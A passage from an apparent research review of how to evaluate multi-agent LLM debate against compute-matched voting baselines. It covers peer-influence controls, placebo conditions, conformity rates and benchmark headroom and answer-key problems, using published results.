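In 356 of the 516 configurations, a baseline did at least as well as the multi-agent system while using no more of a known resource or working under the same resource limit. In 51, the multi-agent system did better under the same limit or while using less. The other 109 were undetermined. The multi-agent systems scored an average of 4.2 points below voting and budget-matched baselines, but more than half of the individual differences were within noise.

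These proportions describe nine studies and shouldn't be read as a success rate for the field. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi did not select the studies through a systematic search, six of the nine were sceptical audits, and Zhang and colleagues supplied 180 of the 516 configurations. Another study reported its baselines as the best score across several entries, which biases the comparison against the multi-agent systems.

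### Nine answers against nine answers

The audit pools many different designs. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, held the design fixed and varied the model. They tested 23 open-weight models, from 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters, and compared a debate with three agents and three rounds against a vote over nine samples from the same model. Each task had 100 questions, apart from the last, in which models wrote biographies of 40 computer scientists and other models checked the claims. These are the average scores in per cent:

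| Task | One answer | Debate | Nine-sample vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |
| Biographies (claims supported) | 54.6 | 55.6 | 64.6 |

On the three middle tasks, debate scored 3.3 to 6.6 points higher than a single answer, but the vote did about as well as debate or better. On the four tasks with an answer key, debate and the vote differed clearly only on CommonsenseQA, where the vote was 2.3 points ahead (p = .011).

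Both systems generated nine answers and wrote about the same number of tokens. Including the tokens read, the debate used 3.4 times as many as the vote, enough for a vote over roughly 30 samples, and took 1.6 times as long. The vote still matched the debate's performance. On arithmetic and GSM8K, where debate was ahead by less than a point, the comparison is inconclusive under the PACE rule because the baseline used fewer tokens.

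Two technical faults with opposite effects nearly led Ferreira and colleagues to report a different result. In long debates between five of the models, the transcript filled the context window, the limit on how much text a model can handle at once, and left no room for a final answer. The software marked the blanks as wrong, so debate initially appeared to score 1.84 points below the vote. After the researchers reran the affected debates with a larger window, the gap was 0.06 points.

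The other fault made debate look better. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, debate was 3.2 points ahead, though not significantly. The software had limited some reasoning models to 4,096 thinking tokens instead of 40,960. Independent samples ran out of tokens partway through a derivation, while agents in later rounds could use their peers' answers. With the full allowance, the vote scored 54.9% and debate 54.3%. An evaluator should therefore count blank and unfinished answers on both sides before comparing scores.

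### Evidence in favour of debate

Wunderlich and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion. They plotted accuracy against cost for many versions of each method, using Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions. A single step-by-step answer scored 64.3%. At up to about 20 times that cost, the best vote scored 68.7% (10 samples), the best debate 70.0% (four agents, two rounds) and the best mixture-of-agents 71.4%.

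Debate scored 1.3 points higher than voting, but each score has a margin of error of about 3 points either way. All the methods answered the same questions, so comparing them question by question could measure the difference more precisely than those margins suggest. Wunderlich and colleagues rely more on the overall pattern than on any one pair of scores, and they found similar patterns on a second benchmark and with a smaller model.

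Picking the best version after seeing the scores also favours methods with more settings to adjust. A debate lets the evaluator vary the number of agents and rounds, while a vote only has the number of samples. In a simulation by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi with 20 designs and no real advantage, failing to account for the search among them produced a false gain 24.6% of the time. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing the settings on one set of questions and testing them on another.

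### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from whether computation is measured in tokens or in running time. Wunderlich and colleagues estimated running time from the number of calculations and the time needed to move the model's weights through memory. On their assumptions about hardware, writing a token takes about 12 times as long as reading one, and most of the extra tokens in a debate are ones that agents read. The treasure chest debate uses as many tokens as nine samples, but by this estimate it takes only about as long as 6.4, so a vote matched to it on time has to be a good deal smaller than one matched on tokens.

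Someone with a fixed number of tokens should compare debate with the nine-sample vote, and someone who cares about time on a graphics processor should compare it with the smaller vote. A debate could beat one of these baselines and lose to the other, so anyone who claims that debate is efficient has to specify which resource they mean.

A tight context window can matter even more. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, studied debates in which reading and reasoning share one limited window. Let $W$ be the size of the window, $q$ the length of the question, $m$ the length of a peer's message and $c$ now a small fixed overhead. With $n$ agents, each has

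$$g = W - q - (n-1)m - c$$

tokens left to reason with. Suppose the window holds 1,200 tokens, the question and each message take 200, and the overhead is negligible. An agent in a group of five reads 800 tokens of messages and has 200 left. An independent sample has 1,000.

Voting did at least as well as debate in 93% of 980 combinations of context window and group size, across five models and four tasks. Voting was significantly better in 57% and debate in 0.5%. With a window of 1,200 tokens, voting led by 42 points, or by 13.7 when the comparison left out debates whose agents had only the minimum room to reason. By 6,000 tokens, the lead was below one point. The 93% therefore reflects small windows more than any general weakness of debate. Nguyen and colleagues note that Wunderlich and colleagues gave each agent its own context, which removes this disadvantage.

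The models differ too. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's debates used an 8-billion-parameter model, while Wunderlich and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter one, and a stronger model may make better use of the text it is given. No single study has varied the cost measure, the window and the model one at a time, so it's hard to say how much each contributes. But the remaining disagreement is fairly small. When the window is ample, debate mostly scores within two or three points of a vote, either above or below it.

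### Keep the final decision rule the same

If a debate ends with a judge and its baseline ends with a vote, they differ in how the final answer is chosen as well as in whether the agents debated. Wunderlich and colleagues used a majority vote in their debates because, they report, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025) found that voting works better than other decision methods on reasoning tasks. A debate could therefore gain or lose several points from its last step alone. If the debate ends in a vote, the baseline should too. If a judge chooses the answer, the same judge should choose the baseline's answer from those of agents that never saw one another's work.

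Ferreira and colleagues show how much the voting rule can matter. They compared three-agent debates, in which one model filled two places and a different model filled the third, with nine samples drawn from the same models in the same proportions. Debate was 2.2 points behind a plain majority vote over the samples and 3.4 points behind a vote weighted by each model's accuracy. Under a third rule, debate was 2.1 points ahead, though this was within the margin of error. The debates and samples were the same in all three comparisons.

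The third rule weights a vote by $\log(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the model's accuracy on its own. The weight is negative when $p$ is below one half. A model that is right 45% of the time on four-option questions does much better than chance, yet this rule counts its vote against the answer it chose. Choosing a rule carelessly can weaken the baseline enough to make debate look useful.

This kind of mismatch probably also explains part of the nine-point gap on biographies. The vote pooled claims from nine biographies before scoring them, while the debate pooled claims from only three. Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge that pooling accounts for part of the vote's advantage.

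### Mixed teams need two comparisons

Many researchers hope that different models will correct one another's mistakes better than copies of one model can. Zhang and colleagues tried this by picking each agent's model at random from a varied set, and reported improvements for all the debate methods they tested. But a mixed debate may beat an unmixed one only because different models make more varied errors, and a vote can take advantage of that without the models exchanging answers or arguments.

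An evaluator can check this with a vote over the same models in the same proportions. Comparing the team with its best member is also useful, since adding weak models to a strong one may be a mistake. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and two others 60%. A debate that brings the team to 85% might beat a vote among the three, but the strong model would have done better alone.

Ferreira and colleagues ran the vote for 80 teams of three different models. Debate scored 88.4%, and the vote over nine samples from the same models scored 89.4%, a difference of 1.04 points (95% interval 0.52 to 1.61). On a fresh set of questions, debate scored 0.93 points lower than the vote. For larger teams, with four different models and five agents, debate and voting scored about the same overall.

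Debate beat the vote in a few groups. Teams of three strong models scored 0.44 points higher with debate than with the vote. Four-model teams in which the weakest model filled two places scored 2.8 points higher with debate on MMLU (0.9 to 4.6). These are two positive results among several dozen comparisons, so they need repeating, but at least the first fits the idea that capable models benefit more from debate.

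Mixed debate looked much better when compared with its best member. In 19 combinations of team and task, all on knowledge questions, it beat that member's single answer by at least 10 points, and by 13.5 points on average. A vote over the same models beat the best member by 16.4 points, so the exchange doesn't seem to have caused the gain.

Even that comparison favours the debate, because the best member answered only once. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends sampling the best model several times and taking a vote among its answers, at the same total cost as the team. He also found that using different models does not automatically improve a vote. Combining Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen2.5 7B made the agents' errors noticeably less correlated but raised the vote's accuracy by only 0.3 points.

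Weak models can lower accuracy in designs where models build on one another's answers. Wunderlich and colleagues found that a mixture-of-agents with three 70-billion-parameter models and two 8-billion-parameter models scored 67.5% on MMLU-Pro, while a version with only three large models scored 70.1%.

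## How can the effect of other agents' arguments be isolated?

Matching the computation doesn't show why an agent changed its answer. Models often change their answers when simply asked again, so a gain in accuracy after debate could come from the second attempt or from the other agents' messages.

Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, report gains after debate but don't separate the effect of other agents' arguments from the effect of more work on the problem. Their agents solved logic puzzles about characters who always tell the truth, always lie, or may do either. After debate, the majority answer was right more often, rising from 17.3% to 69.3% on puzzles with four characters and from 3.3% to 36.0% on puzzles with eight. Wu and colleagues credit the debate, but the agents also went through each puzzle again, one character at a time, with a chance to revise at every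 step, and a supervising model broke ties. The study did not test agents doing the same work alone, so how much they would have gained is unknown.

### Five ways to ask again

An evaluator can separate these causes by saving an agent's first answer and continuing from it in several ways, each in a fresh call to the model. Take the agent that answered 665 to the treasure chest problem. In every condition it sees the problem and its own 665, and the rest varies:

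| Condition | What else the agent gets |
|---|---|
| Answer again | An instruction to answer again |
| Reconsider alone | An instruction to reconsider |
| Answers only | The same instruction, plus the peers' answers (595 and 595) |
| Answers with reasons | The same, plus the peers' working |
| Placebo | The same, with irrelevant text in place of the peers' working |

When an agent is simply told to answer again, any change in its answer comes from the randomness of sampling. Telling it to reconsider may also suggest that something is wrong, so the difference between the two rates of change measures the effect of the wording. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* reports that GPT-4o agents answering the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond changed 8.8% of their answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider.

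The control is a condition in which each agent reconsiders its answer alone. The difference between this condition and the answers-only condition is the effect of knowing what the other agents chose. An agent that switches to 595 in the answers-only condition can rely only on how many others chose it, though that is decent evidence when the other agents are usually right.

Adding the peers' reasoning to the prompt shows what it contributes, but it also makes the prompt much longer, which alone can affect a model's answers. The placebo therefore keeps the peers' answers and replaces their reasoning with irrelevant text of about the same length. Some researchers replace the whole message instead, as Qian did on opinion questions, which measures the combined effect of the answer and the argument.

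The rates of corrective and harmful change that set the threshold $p^*$ also need to be measured both with and without peers.

### Five GPT-4o agents on disputed exam questions

In the main experiment of *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, five GPT-4o agents first answered 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions independently. They disagreed on 1,048, of which 1,040 have complete records, giving 5,200 agent-question pairs. Each agent then answered each disputed question three more times in separate calls, once alone, once seeing the other four agents' answers, and once seeing both those answers and the reasoning behind them. The request to reconsider was the same each time.

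Agents changed about 37% of their answers when working alone, 46.9% when they saw the other agents' answers, and 50.6% when they also saw the reasoning. The rate alone was therefore nearly three-quarters of the rate with a full exchange.

The researchers then set aside the 1,923 pairs in which the answer changed without input from peers. In 960 (29.3%) of the remaining 3,277, the answer switched to a peer's when only the peers' answers were shown. In another 487, it switched to a peer's only when the reasoning was shown.

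| When the answer changed | Pairs | Corrective | Harmful | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 1,923 | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Only with peers' answers in view | 960 | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Only with peers' reasoning in view | 487 | 146 | 166 | 175 |

Agents that changed their answers on their own made 1.6 corrective changes for every harmful one. Those that followed the others' answers without seeing their reasons made 1.2, and those that changed only after reading the reasons lost slightly more right answers than they gained. The last group excludes agents that the answers alone had already persuaded, so this result doesn't show that reasons do harm in general.

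The 29.3% may well overstate peer influence, because a single call decides whether an agent counts as steady. Suppose an agent picks each of two answers half the time. It has an even chance of passing the no-peer test and then an even chance of switching in the next call. If it switches to an answer that a peer holds, it counts as a follower even though it ignored its peers. A second no-peer call would show how many "steady" agents change without peers. The simple difference between the two conditions is only about 10 points, but it can understate peer influence, since peers can also keep an agent from changing.

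### More right answers, but no better vote

The same experiment allows a comparison of individual and group accuracy. Individual accuracy here covers the disputed questions, and majority accuracy covers all 4,900.

| Condition | Individual accuracy | Majority accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 36.88% | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Reconsider alone | 42.17% | 77.35% | 4,469 |
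| Answers only | 44.48% | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| Answers with reasons | 45.87% | 77.35% | 7,019 |

Individual accuracy rose by 9.0 points, and 5.3 of those came without any peers. Selection probably explains part of the 5.3. A question that GPT-4o nearly always gets right still counts as disputed when one of the five agents gets it wrong, and that agent will usually be right the next time. All the conditions start from the same errors, so selection doesn't explain the other 3.7 points, which peers added.

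Those 3.7 points did not carry over to the majority vote. Compared with having agents reconsider alone, the full exchange corrected 107 majority answers and made 107 others wrong. Majority accuracy was 77.35% in both conditions (95% interval for the difference −0.59 to +0.59 points), and the exchange used 57% more tokens.

As in the earlier two-question example, an agent that joins a majority that is already right raises individual accuracy without changing the vote. Peer pressure favours such corrections. To improve the vote, a correct minority usually has to persuade agents in a wrong majority, which is harder because the minority is outnumbered.

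### Did any peer have the right answer?

An agent can't adopt the right answer from its peers if none of them has it. Of the 1,811 steady GPT-4o agents that started out wrong, 49.2% had no correct peer and 11.3% faced a majority of correct peers. Ignoring this makes peer influence look neutral, because after seeing the others' answers, 20.1% of the steady agents that started out right adopted a wrong answer and 19.3% of those that started out wrong adopted the right one. But among those that started out wrong and had at least one correct peer, 37.9% adopted the right answer.

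That comparison is still uneven, because agents whose first answer was right tended to have more peers who agreed with them, and agreement makes agents less likely to switch. The next table therefore splits the rates by how many of the four peers shared the agent's first answer. Each cell gives the rate with answers only, then the rate with reasons.

| Peers sharing the agent's answer | Right agent adopts a wrong answer | Wrong agent adopts the right answer |
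|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.4% / 95.9% | 60.1% / 75.8% |
| 1 | 41.6% / 61.3% | 47.9% / 73.1% |
| 2 | 22.4% / 24.9% | 34.0% / 43.5% |
| 3 | 6.3% / 6.5% | 18.9% / 14.8% |

With both groups weighted to the same levels of support, the rate of corrective adoption was higher than that of harmful adoption, at 33.1% against 24.4% when agents saw only answers and 40.4% against 32.1% when they also saw reasons. GPT-4o does seem to recognise right answers. But the gap was about as large without reasons, so the reasons made agents more likely to change their answers without making them noticeably better at choosing which answer to adopt. The most worrying result is in the top row, where a right agent with no support gave up its answer 68.4% of the time when it saw only answers and 95.9% of the time when it also saw reasons, though only 98 agents were in that position.

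The researchers also tested availability directly by taking 250 questions on which an agent was wrong and steady, and setting the four peer answers themselves. The agent's accuracy was 5.6% with no correct peer answers, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three.

Telling agents to resist their peers doesn't solve the problem. In another test, the prompt warned agents not to switch merely because others had chosen differently. In the fifth of cases where agents were most likely to follow a peer, harmful adoption fell by 1.4 points and corrective adoption by 2.1, with no detectable change in accuracy.

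### Answers fixed before the reasoning

A debate transcript typically shows an agent reading its peers' replies, reasoning about them, and then giving a new answer. Batra and colleagues tested whether the agent decides only after this reasoning. They took replies in which an agent had changed its answer, removed all the reasoning, and forced the agent to choose an option immediately. If the forced choice matched the answer in the full reply, they counted the change as already fixed before the reasoning began.

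| Model | Changes already fixed, debate | Changes already fixed, alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

In roughly half to two-thirds of the changes during debate, then, the agent would have given its new answer even without writing the reasoning that appears to lead to it, so transcripts are poor evidence of what persuaded each agent.

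The peers' arguments may still have persuaded the agent, because it had read them before the forced choice. To check, Batra and colleagues gave agents different parts of the peers' messages and measured the odds of a peer's answer relative to the agent's own. For Qwen, the answer alone multiplied those odds by about 1.8, the reasoning without its final answer line by about 3.7, and the full message by about 7. On a logarithmic scale, the reasoning accounted for 69% of the two parts' combined effect. Some of the reasoning's effect may come from the answer, since a worked solution usually indicates its answer even without the last line.

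For Qwen, the separate effects of the two parts added up to the effect of the full message on that scale. For Llama, the full message had more effect than the parts combined, and for Gemma it had less. The effect of reasons can therefore depend on whether the agent also sees the answers, so a single subtraction doesn't fully measure it.

An agent's answer also depends on how the texts it reads are labelled. When the researchers relabelled a peer's text as the agent's own earlier opinion, without changing the text itself, the odds that the agent would give the answer in that text rose by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7. An evaluator should therefore label the agent's first answer the same way in every condition.

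### How often agents abandon right answers

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, ran teams of ten identical agents for three rounds on GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with large, awkward numbers, and MMLU-Hard, a set of difficult MMLU subjects. They compared debate with having each agent reconsider its answer alone, and with a placebo in which agents read reasoning about unrelated problems from the same test. All figures are percentages, and the last three columns give the accuracy of the team's vote.

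| Model and test | Right answers abandoned in debate | Wrong answers corrected in debate | Debate | Alone | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 6.9 | 18.8 | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 70.0 | 10.7 | 20.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 10.9 | 8.0 | 39.3 | 41.0 | 40.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 12.9 | 18.9 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 65.0 |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 14.8 | 17.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
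| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | 21.4 | 15.8 | 45.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 |

Debate scored lower than reconsidering alone in all six rows. For Qwen and Ministral, debate scored significantly lower than the better of the two controls on both tests, but the differences for Llama could be due to chance.

Bertalanič and Fortuna blame exposure to peers for the right answers that agents abandoned, but their control contradicts this for Qwen on GSM-Hard. Agents abandoned 6.9% of their right answers when exposed to peers and 6.2% when reconsidering alone, so peers account for less than one percentage point of the loss.

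Ministral's 70.0% is different, because debate left the team almost 28 points below what Ministral scored alone. But the placebo also lowered its score by 17 points. A good part of the damage may therefore come from long prompts full of others' reasoning, whether or not that reasoning is relevant to the problem.

Long prompts can also make a model appear to have changed its answer when it hasn't. In an earlier run on MMLU-Hard, with replies limited to 350 tokens, 82.2% of Ministral's final-round debate replies had no usable answer, compared with 30.3% when it worked alone. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens, as in the table, cut debate's deficit from 26.3 points to 3.3.

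### What these controls cannot show

A placebo can affect a model in unintended ways. Qwen scored highest on GSM-Hard with the placebo, and Bertalanič and Fortuna suggest that the unrelated solutions may have contained useful arithmetic or formatting. The placebo prompts were also shorter than the debate prompts (about 11,100 tokens per problem, compared with 15,800), so they didn't fully control for length.

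Batra and colleagues had a similar difficulty in their forced-choice test with Qwen. They replaced the agent's own reasoning with either a neutral sentence, repeated to the same length, or reasoning about a different question. With the neutral text, a gap of 47 points remained between debate and working alone. The unrelated reasoning shrank the gap from 43 points to under 5, but mostly by raising the share of already fixed changes among agents working alone from about 22% to 48%. It evidently disturbed the measurement, so the smaller gap is weak evidence about the effect of peers.

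The same placebo can even push different models in opposite directions. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, a single peer gave a wrong answer and either just asserted that it was correct or added vague paragraphs that would fit any question. The test used 500 cases chosen because GPT-4o had seemed easy to sway. These are the shares of agents that adopted the wrong answer:

| What the peer gave | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
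|---|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Vague text | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Specific but wrong argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

Vague text affected GPT-4o as an argument would, but affected DeepSeek almost as a warning would. Using that text as the placebo would therefore make a real argument look weaker with GPT-4o and stronger with DeepSeek. Running two or three kinds of placebo would help guard against this with little extra effort.

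Tests with one exchange can also miss slower effects. Batra and colleagues followed some debates for twelve rounds and calculated how many independent voters the three agents were equivalent to on questions where they had initially disagreed. The agents were equivalent to 1.5 to 1.9 voters after the first exchange and 1.02 to 1.07 after the twelfth. Agents that spent twelve rounds reconsidering alone were still equivalent to 1.7 to 2.1. But longer tests make causes harder to trace, because the debating and solitary agents no longer hold the same answers after the first exchange. A difference in round five therefore reflects everything that has happened since round one.

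The no-peer control can also be a weak baseline. Llama's accuracy gain from debate was clearer when compared with reconsidering alone than with a vote on the first answers, but only because Llama became less accurate when it reconsidered alone. Evaluators should therefore report both comparisons.

How often agents change their answers varies widely between models, so a rate measured on one model is a poor guide to another. On the MMLU-Pro questions where each model's own agents disagreed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers without seeing peers' answers, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. When Qwen3-Plus could see its peers' answers, it changed 47.8%, so subtracting the no-peer rate gives a negative peer effect, even though some of its agents followed their peers. In Wu and colleagues' logic puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite agents that began a round in a wrong majority ended it with the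 right answer 3.6% of the time, compared with 34.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash agents.

Reasoning models may behave differently again. Bertalanič and Fortuna ran Qwen3-8B in thinking mode on 100 questions from each test, and it changed only 2.2% to 6.1% of its answers per round. On MMLU-Hard, debate scored 90.0% and reconsidering alone scored 87.0%. On GSM-Hard, the scores were 72.0% and 73.6%. With so few questions, both differences could easily be noise.

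## Which factual benchmarks can reveal a gain from debate?

Suppose five agents all give the correct answer, 595, to the treasure chest problem. Debate can't improve that answer. If all five give the wrong answer, 665, there is room to improve, but none of their messages contains the right answer. On a benchmark full of questions like these, even a useful debate procedure would show no gain.

A suitable benchmark has questions that the agents, as a group, get wrong without debate even though at least one of them is right. This requires agents that don't all make the same errors. The benchmark also needs a reliable answer key and questions that the models didn't see in training. Few of the benchmarks used in debate studies meet all these conditions, and several are now too easy for the strongest models.

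### How much room is left

Headroom is the distance between the score without debate and the best score the task allows. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, lists a GPQA Diamond score of 96.0% for it and scores between 92.6% and 95.3% for five other recent models. The top MMLU-Pro score on *MMLU Pro*, a leaderboard from the model-testing company Vals AI, was 92.38% in September 2026. Vals AI has stopped running both tests on new models because the scores are too close to the maximum.

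OpenAI's comparison leaves out GSM8K, and even small models have little room left to improve on that test. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, measured about 89% to 91% accuracy for single models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | High scores | Models that still have room |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | About 90% for 7–8B models | Few, apart from older or very small ones |
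| MMLU-Pro | 92.4% (Claude Fable 5.1) | Llama 3.1 8B (40.8% with one answer), GPT-4o (76.2% with a five-agent vote) |
| GPQA Diamond | 96.0% (GPT-6 Astra) | GPT-4o mini (44.2%), Llama 3.3 70B (50.0%), Claude Haiku 4.5 with thinking (72.2%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 65.0% (Claude Fable 5.1) | All four models that OpenAI lists |

A small model doesn't guarantee room. In Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* ranking, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.8 scores 88.9%, far above GPT-4o mini.

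GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so a model that scores 96.0% gets eight wrong. If debate corrected four of those answers and made no right answers wrong, the score would rise by two points. But if each change were equally likely to help or hurt, four changes would all go in the same direction one time in eight. Debate would have to correct at least six of the eight, without making any right answers wrong, for the gain to be significant at the .05 level. The benchmark could still reveal harm, because debate could change any of the 190 right answers to wrong ones.

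MMLU-Pro is much larger than GPQA Diamond, which makes small changes easier to measure. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives a margin of ±0.27 points for that model's MMLU-Pro score and ±1.86 for its GPQA Diamond score. A one-point gain from debate could show up on MMLU-Pro if the remaining errors are the models' mistakes and not mistakes in the answer key.

Researchers who want to study the strongest models need harder tests, but these soon become too easy. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), leading models gained 30 percentage points in a single year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. A commercial service can also answer with a different model from the one being tested. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5, a safety mechanism sent about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions, to Claude Opus 4.8. A debate meant to be between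 copies of Fable 5 could therefore include another model.

Researchers have not agreed on a single-agent score above which debate stops helping. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi discusses a 2026 study by Kim and colleagues in which adding agents lowered performance on tasks where one agent already scored above about 45%. He found no such threshold in the results he collected from other studies.

### Is the right answer available?

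Agents in a debate mostly choose among answers one of them already has, so the achievable gain is usually smaller than the headroom. He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *Minority Sentinel*. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 debated 1,754 questions from six benchmarks for two rounds. They ended with a 2 to 1 split on 39.1% of the questions, and the lone agent was right in about a quarter of those splits.

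A majority vote scored 74.3%. Picking the correct side every time the agents split would have scored 84.3%, so better choices between their answers could have recovered at most ten of the 25.7 points that the majority vote missed.

He and colleagues then trained a small classifier to decide when to side with the minority, using features of the debate such as how often agents changed position. It overturned 48 votes, 39 of them correctly, and raised accuracy by 1.7 points. That gain is probably overstated, because they tuned the classifier's cut-offs on the same predictions they scored. When GPT-4o judged the same debates, it overturned 164 votes, 94 of them wrongly, and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points.

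The ten points may be an overestimate. The three-model vote scored only 70.8% on GSM8K and 54.9% on CommonsenseQA, while in Choi and colleagues' tests a vote among five copies of the small Llama 3.1 8B scored 87.3% and 78.0%. A harder sample of questions or a fault in extracting answers could explain the low scores. An extraction fault would create room for improvement that has nothing to do with reasoning.

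Guessing inflates the perfect chooser's score too. If three agents guess at random on a four-option question, at least one of them is right 58% of the time. No argument could show which one, because none of them knows the answer. When only one agent is right, sampling new answers from it would help distinguish knowledge from guessing, since an agent that knows the answer should usually give it again.

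### Errors that the agents do not share

Different models can help one another only if they make different mistakes. Chen and colleagues tested this on ReaLMistake, a benchmark in which models judge whether another model's response contains an error. They counted a pair of models as right whenever either one was, which is the best case for combining their answers. Scored this way, pairs made 18% to 77% fewer errors than the better model alone.

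That range is less impressive than it looks, because on a yes-or-no question one of two disagreeing agents must be right. Two agents that answer by tossing separate coins are each wrong half the time but both wrong only a quarter of the time, so picking the right answer whenever they disagree would halve their error rate.

Chen and colleagues then compared three ways of debating. In competitive debate, the agents argue for opposite verdicts in front of a judge. In consensus debate, they try to agree. In collaborative debate, they add missing evidence, point out weaknesses in their own claims and concede good points, while the software checks that their quotations match the source.

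The table gives average results over ten runs on GPT-4's responses. The score is F2, which combines the share of errors found and the share of reported errors that were real, with more weight on the first. In protocols with a judge, the first model in each pair also serves as the judge.

| Pair | Better model alone | Competitive | Consensus | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
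| Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o mini, Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

The same models' scores on the same questions differed by up to 37 points depending on the debate protocol. A poor benchmark result can therefore reflect the protocol, even when the agents' errors differ enough for debate to help. When two models were evenly matched, collaborative debate scored two to three points higher than the better one. When the partner was the much weaker Mistral Small, collaborative debate helped Llama but slightly hurt GPT-4o mini.

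Chen and colleagues explain the differences with a model of incentives. A competitive debater tries to win whether or not its side is right, so there can be an equilibrium in which the judge learns nothing from its messages. Agents whose only goal is to agree may drop a disagreement that the judge needed to hear. This explanation is plausible, but the proofs apply to players who actually pursue these goals, and the language models were only given prompts describing the goals.

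F2 can overstate a gain from debate because it weights recall more heavily than precision. If 60% of responses contain an error, a model that flags every response gets an F2 of 88. Debate could therefore raise F2 just by making agents flag more responses. In a single run with GPT-4o mini and Llama, collaborative debate beat GPT-4o mini alone by 4.1 points on F2 but by only 1.4 on F1, which weights precision and recall equally.

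Collaborative debate showed no gain on GSM8K, where there was little room for improvement. It scored 20.0% on the 30 competition problems of AIME 2024, compared with 13.3% for the better single model with the same number of calls, but that is a difference of only two problems.

### Wrong keys and remembered answers

When the answer key is wrong, a debate loses points for moving agents to the correct answer and gains points for moving them to the key's wrong one. This matters most when scores are already close to the maximum. Suppose a model disagrees with the key on eight questions, but on three of them the model is right and the key is wrong. A debate that corrected the five real errors would still be marked wrong on the other three.

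He and colleagues found that three of the nine votes their classifier wrongly overturned came from questions with more than one reasonable reading. GPQA Diamond includes only questions that expert validators answered correctly, which helps guard against such ambiguity. Evaluators can also inspect the questions where every agent agrees on an answer that differs from the answer key. They should do this before they see which system benefits from removing a question.

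If a question was in a model's training data, copies of that model may all remember the answer, leaving no disagreement and no room for improvement. In a mixed team, one model may have been trained on a question that the others haven't seen. If it then persuades them, the score rises only because the debate spread a memorized answer.

Exposure may have a large effect on scores. In OpenAI's cybersecurity results, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which is based on known software vulnerabilities, and 39.0% on a version built from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and 5.5%. The newer tasks may also be harder, so exposure may not explain the whole difference.

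### Counting only disputed questions

Debate rarely changes the result on questions where all the agents already agree, so many evaluators leave those questions out. This makes better use of a limited budget, but it measures the effect of debate only on disputed questions. In the GPT-4o experiment on MMLU-Pro, peers added 3.7 points on disputed questions, which is about 0.8 points over the whole test, assuming that debate would not have changed the score on the other questions.

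A debate system can also use disagreement to decide when to debate, as Chen and colleagues' collaborative protocol does. This is a legitimate way to save money if the final score covers every question, including those the system did not debate.

In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) examined what happens when agents also debate the undisputed questions. They used 300 questions from MuSiQue, which require combining facts from several passages. They tested each of two small models with a single answer, a vote over three answers, and a two-agent debate with a moderator.

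| Model | One answer | Vote | Debate | Perfect chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.7% | 40.3% | 43.7% | 57.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 48.3% | 49.0% | 47.0% | 62.7% |

Here, a perfect chooser that picked whichever of the three procedures happened to be right on each question would beat the best single procedure by about 14 points for both models. Some of that gain is luck, as with the choice between agents. Each procedure had a limit of 960 tokens per question, but Llama typically used 518 in debates and 26 in votes, so it also had more opportunity to reason in the debates.

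Hu and colleagues then sorted the questions by how much the three votes agreed. Below, "corrected" means the vote was wrong and the debate was right, and "lost" means the reverse.

| Three votes | Llama: vote right | Corrected | Lost | Ministral: vote right | Corrected | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 52% | 17 | 18 | 74% | 5 | 8 |
| Two agree | 43% | 14 | 17 | 52% | 8 | 16 |
| All differ | 16% | 16 | 2 | 19% | 14 | 9 |

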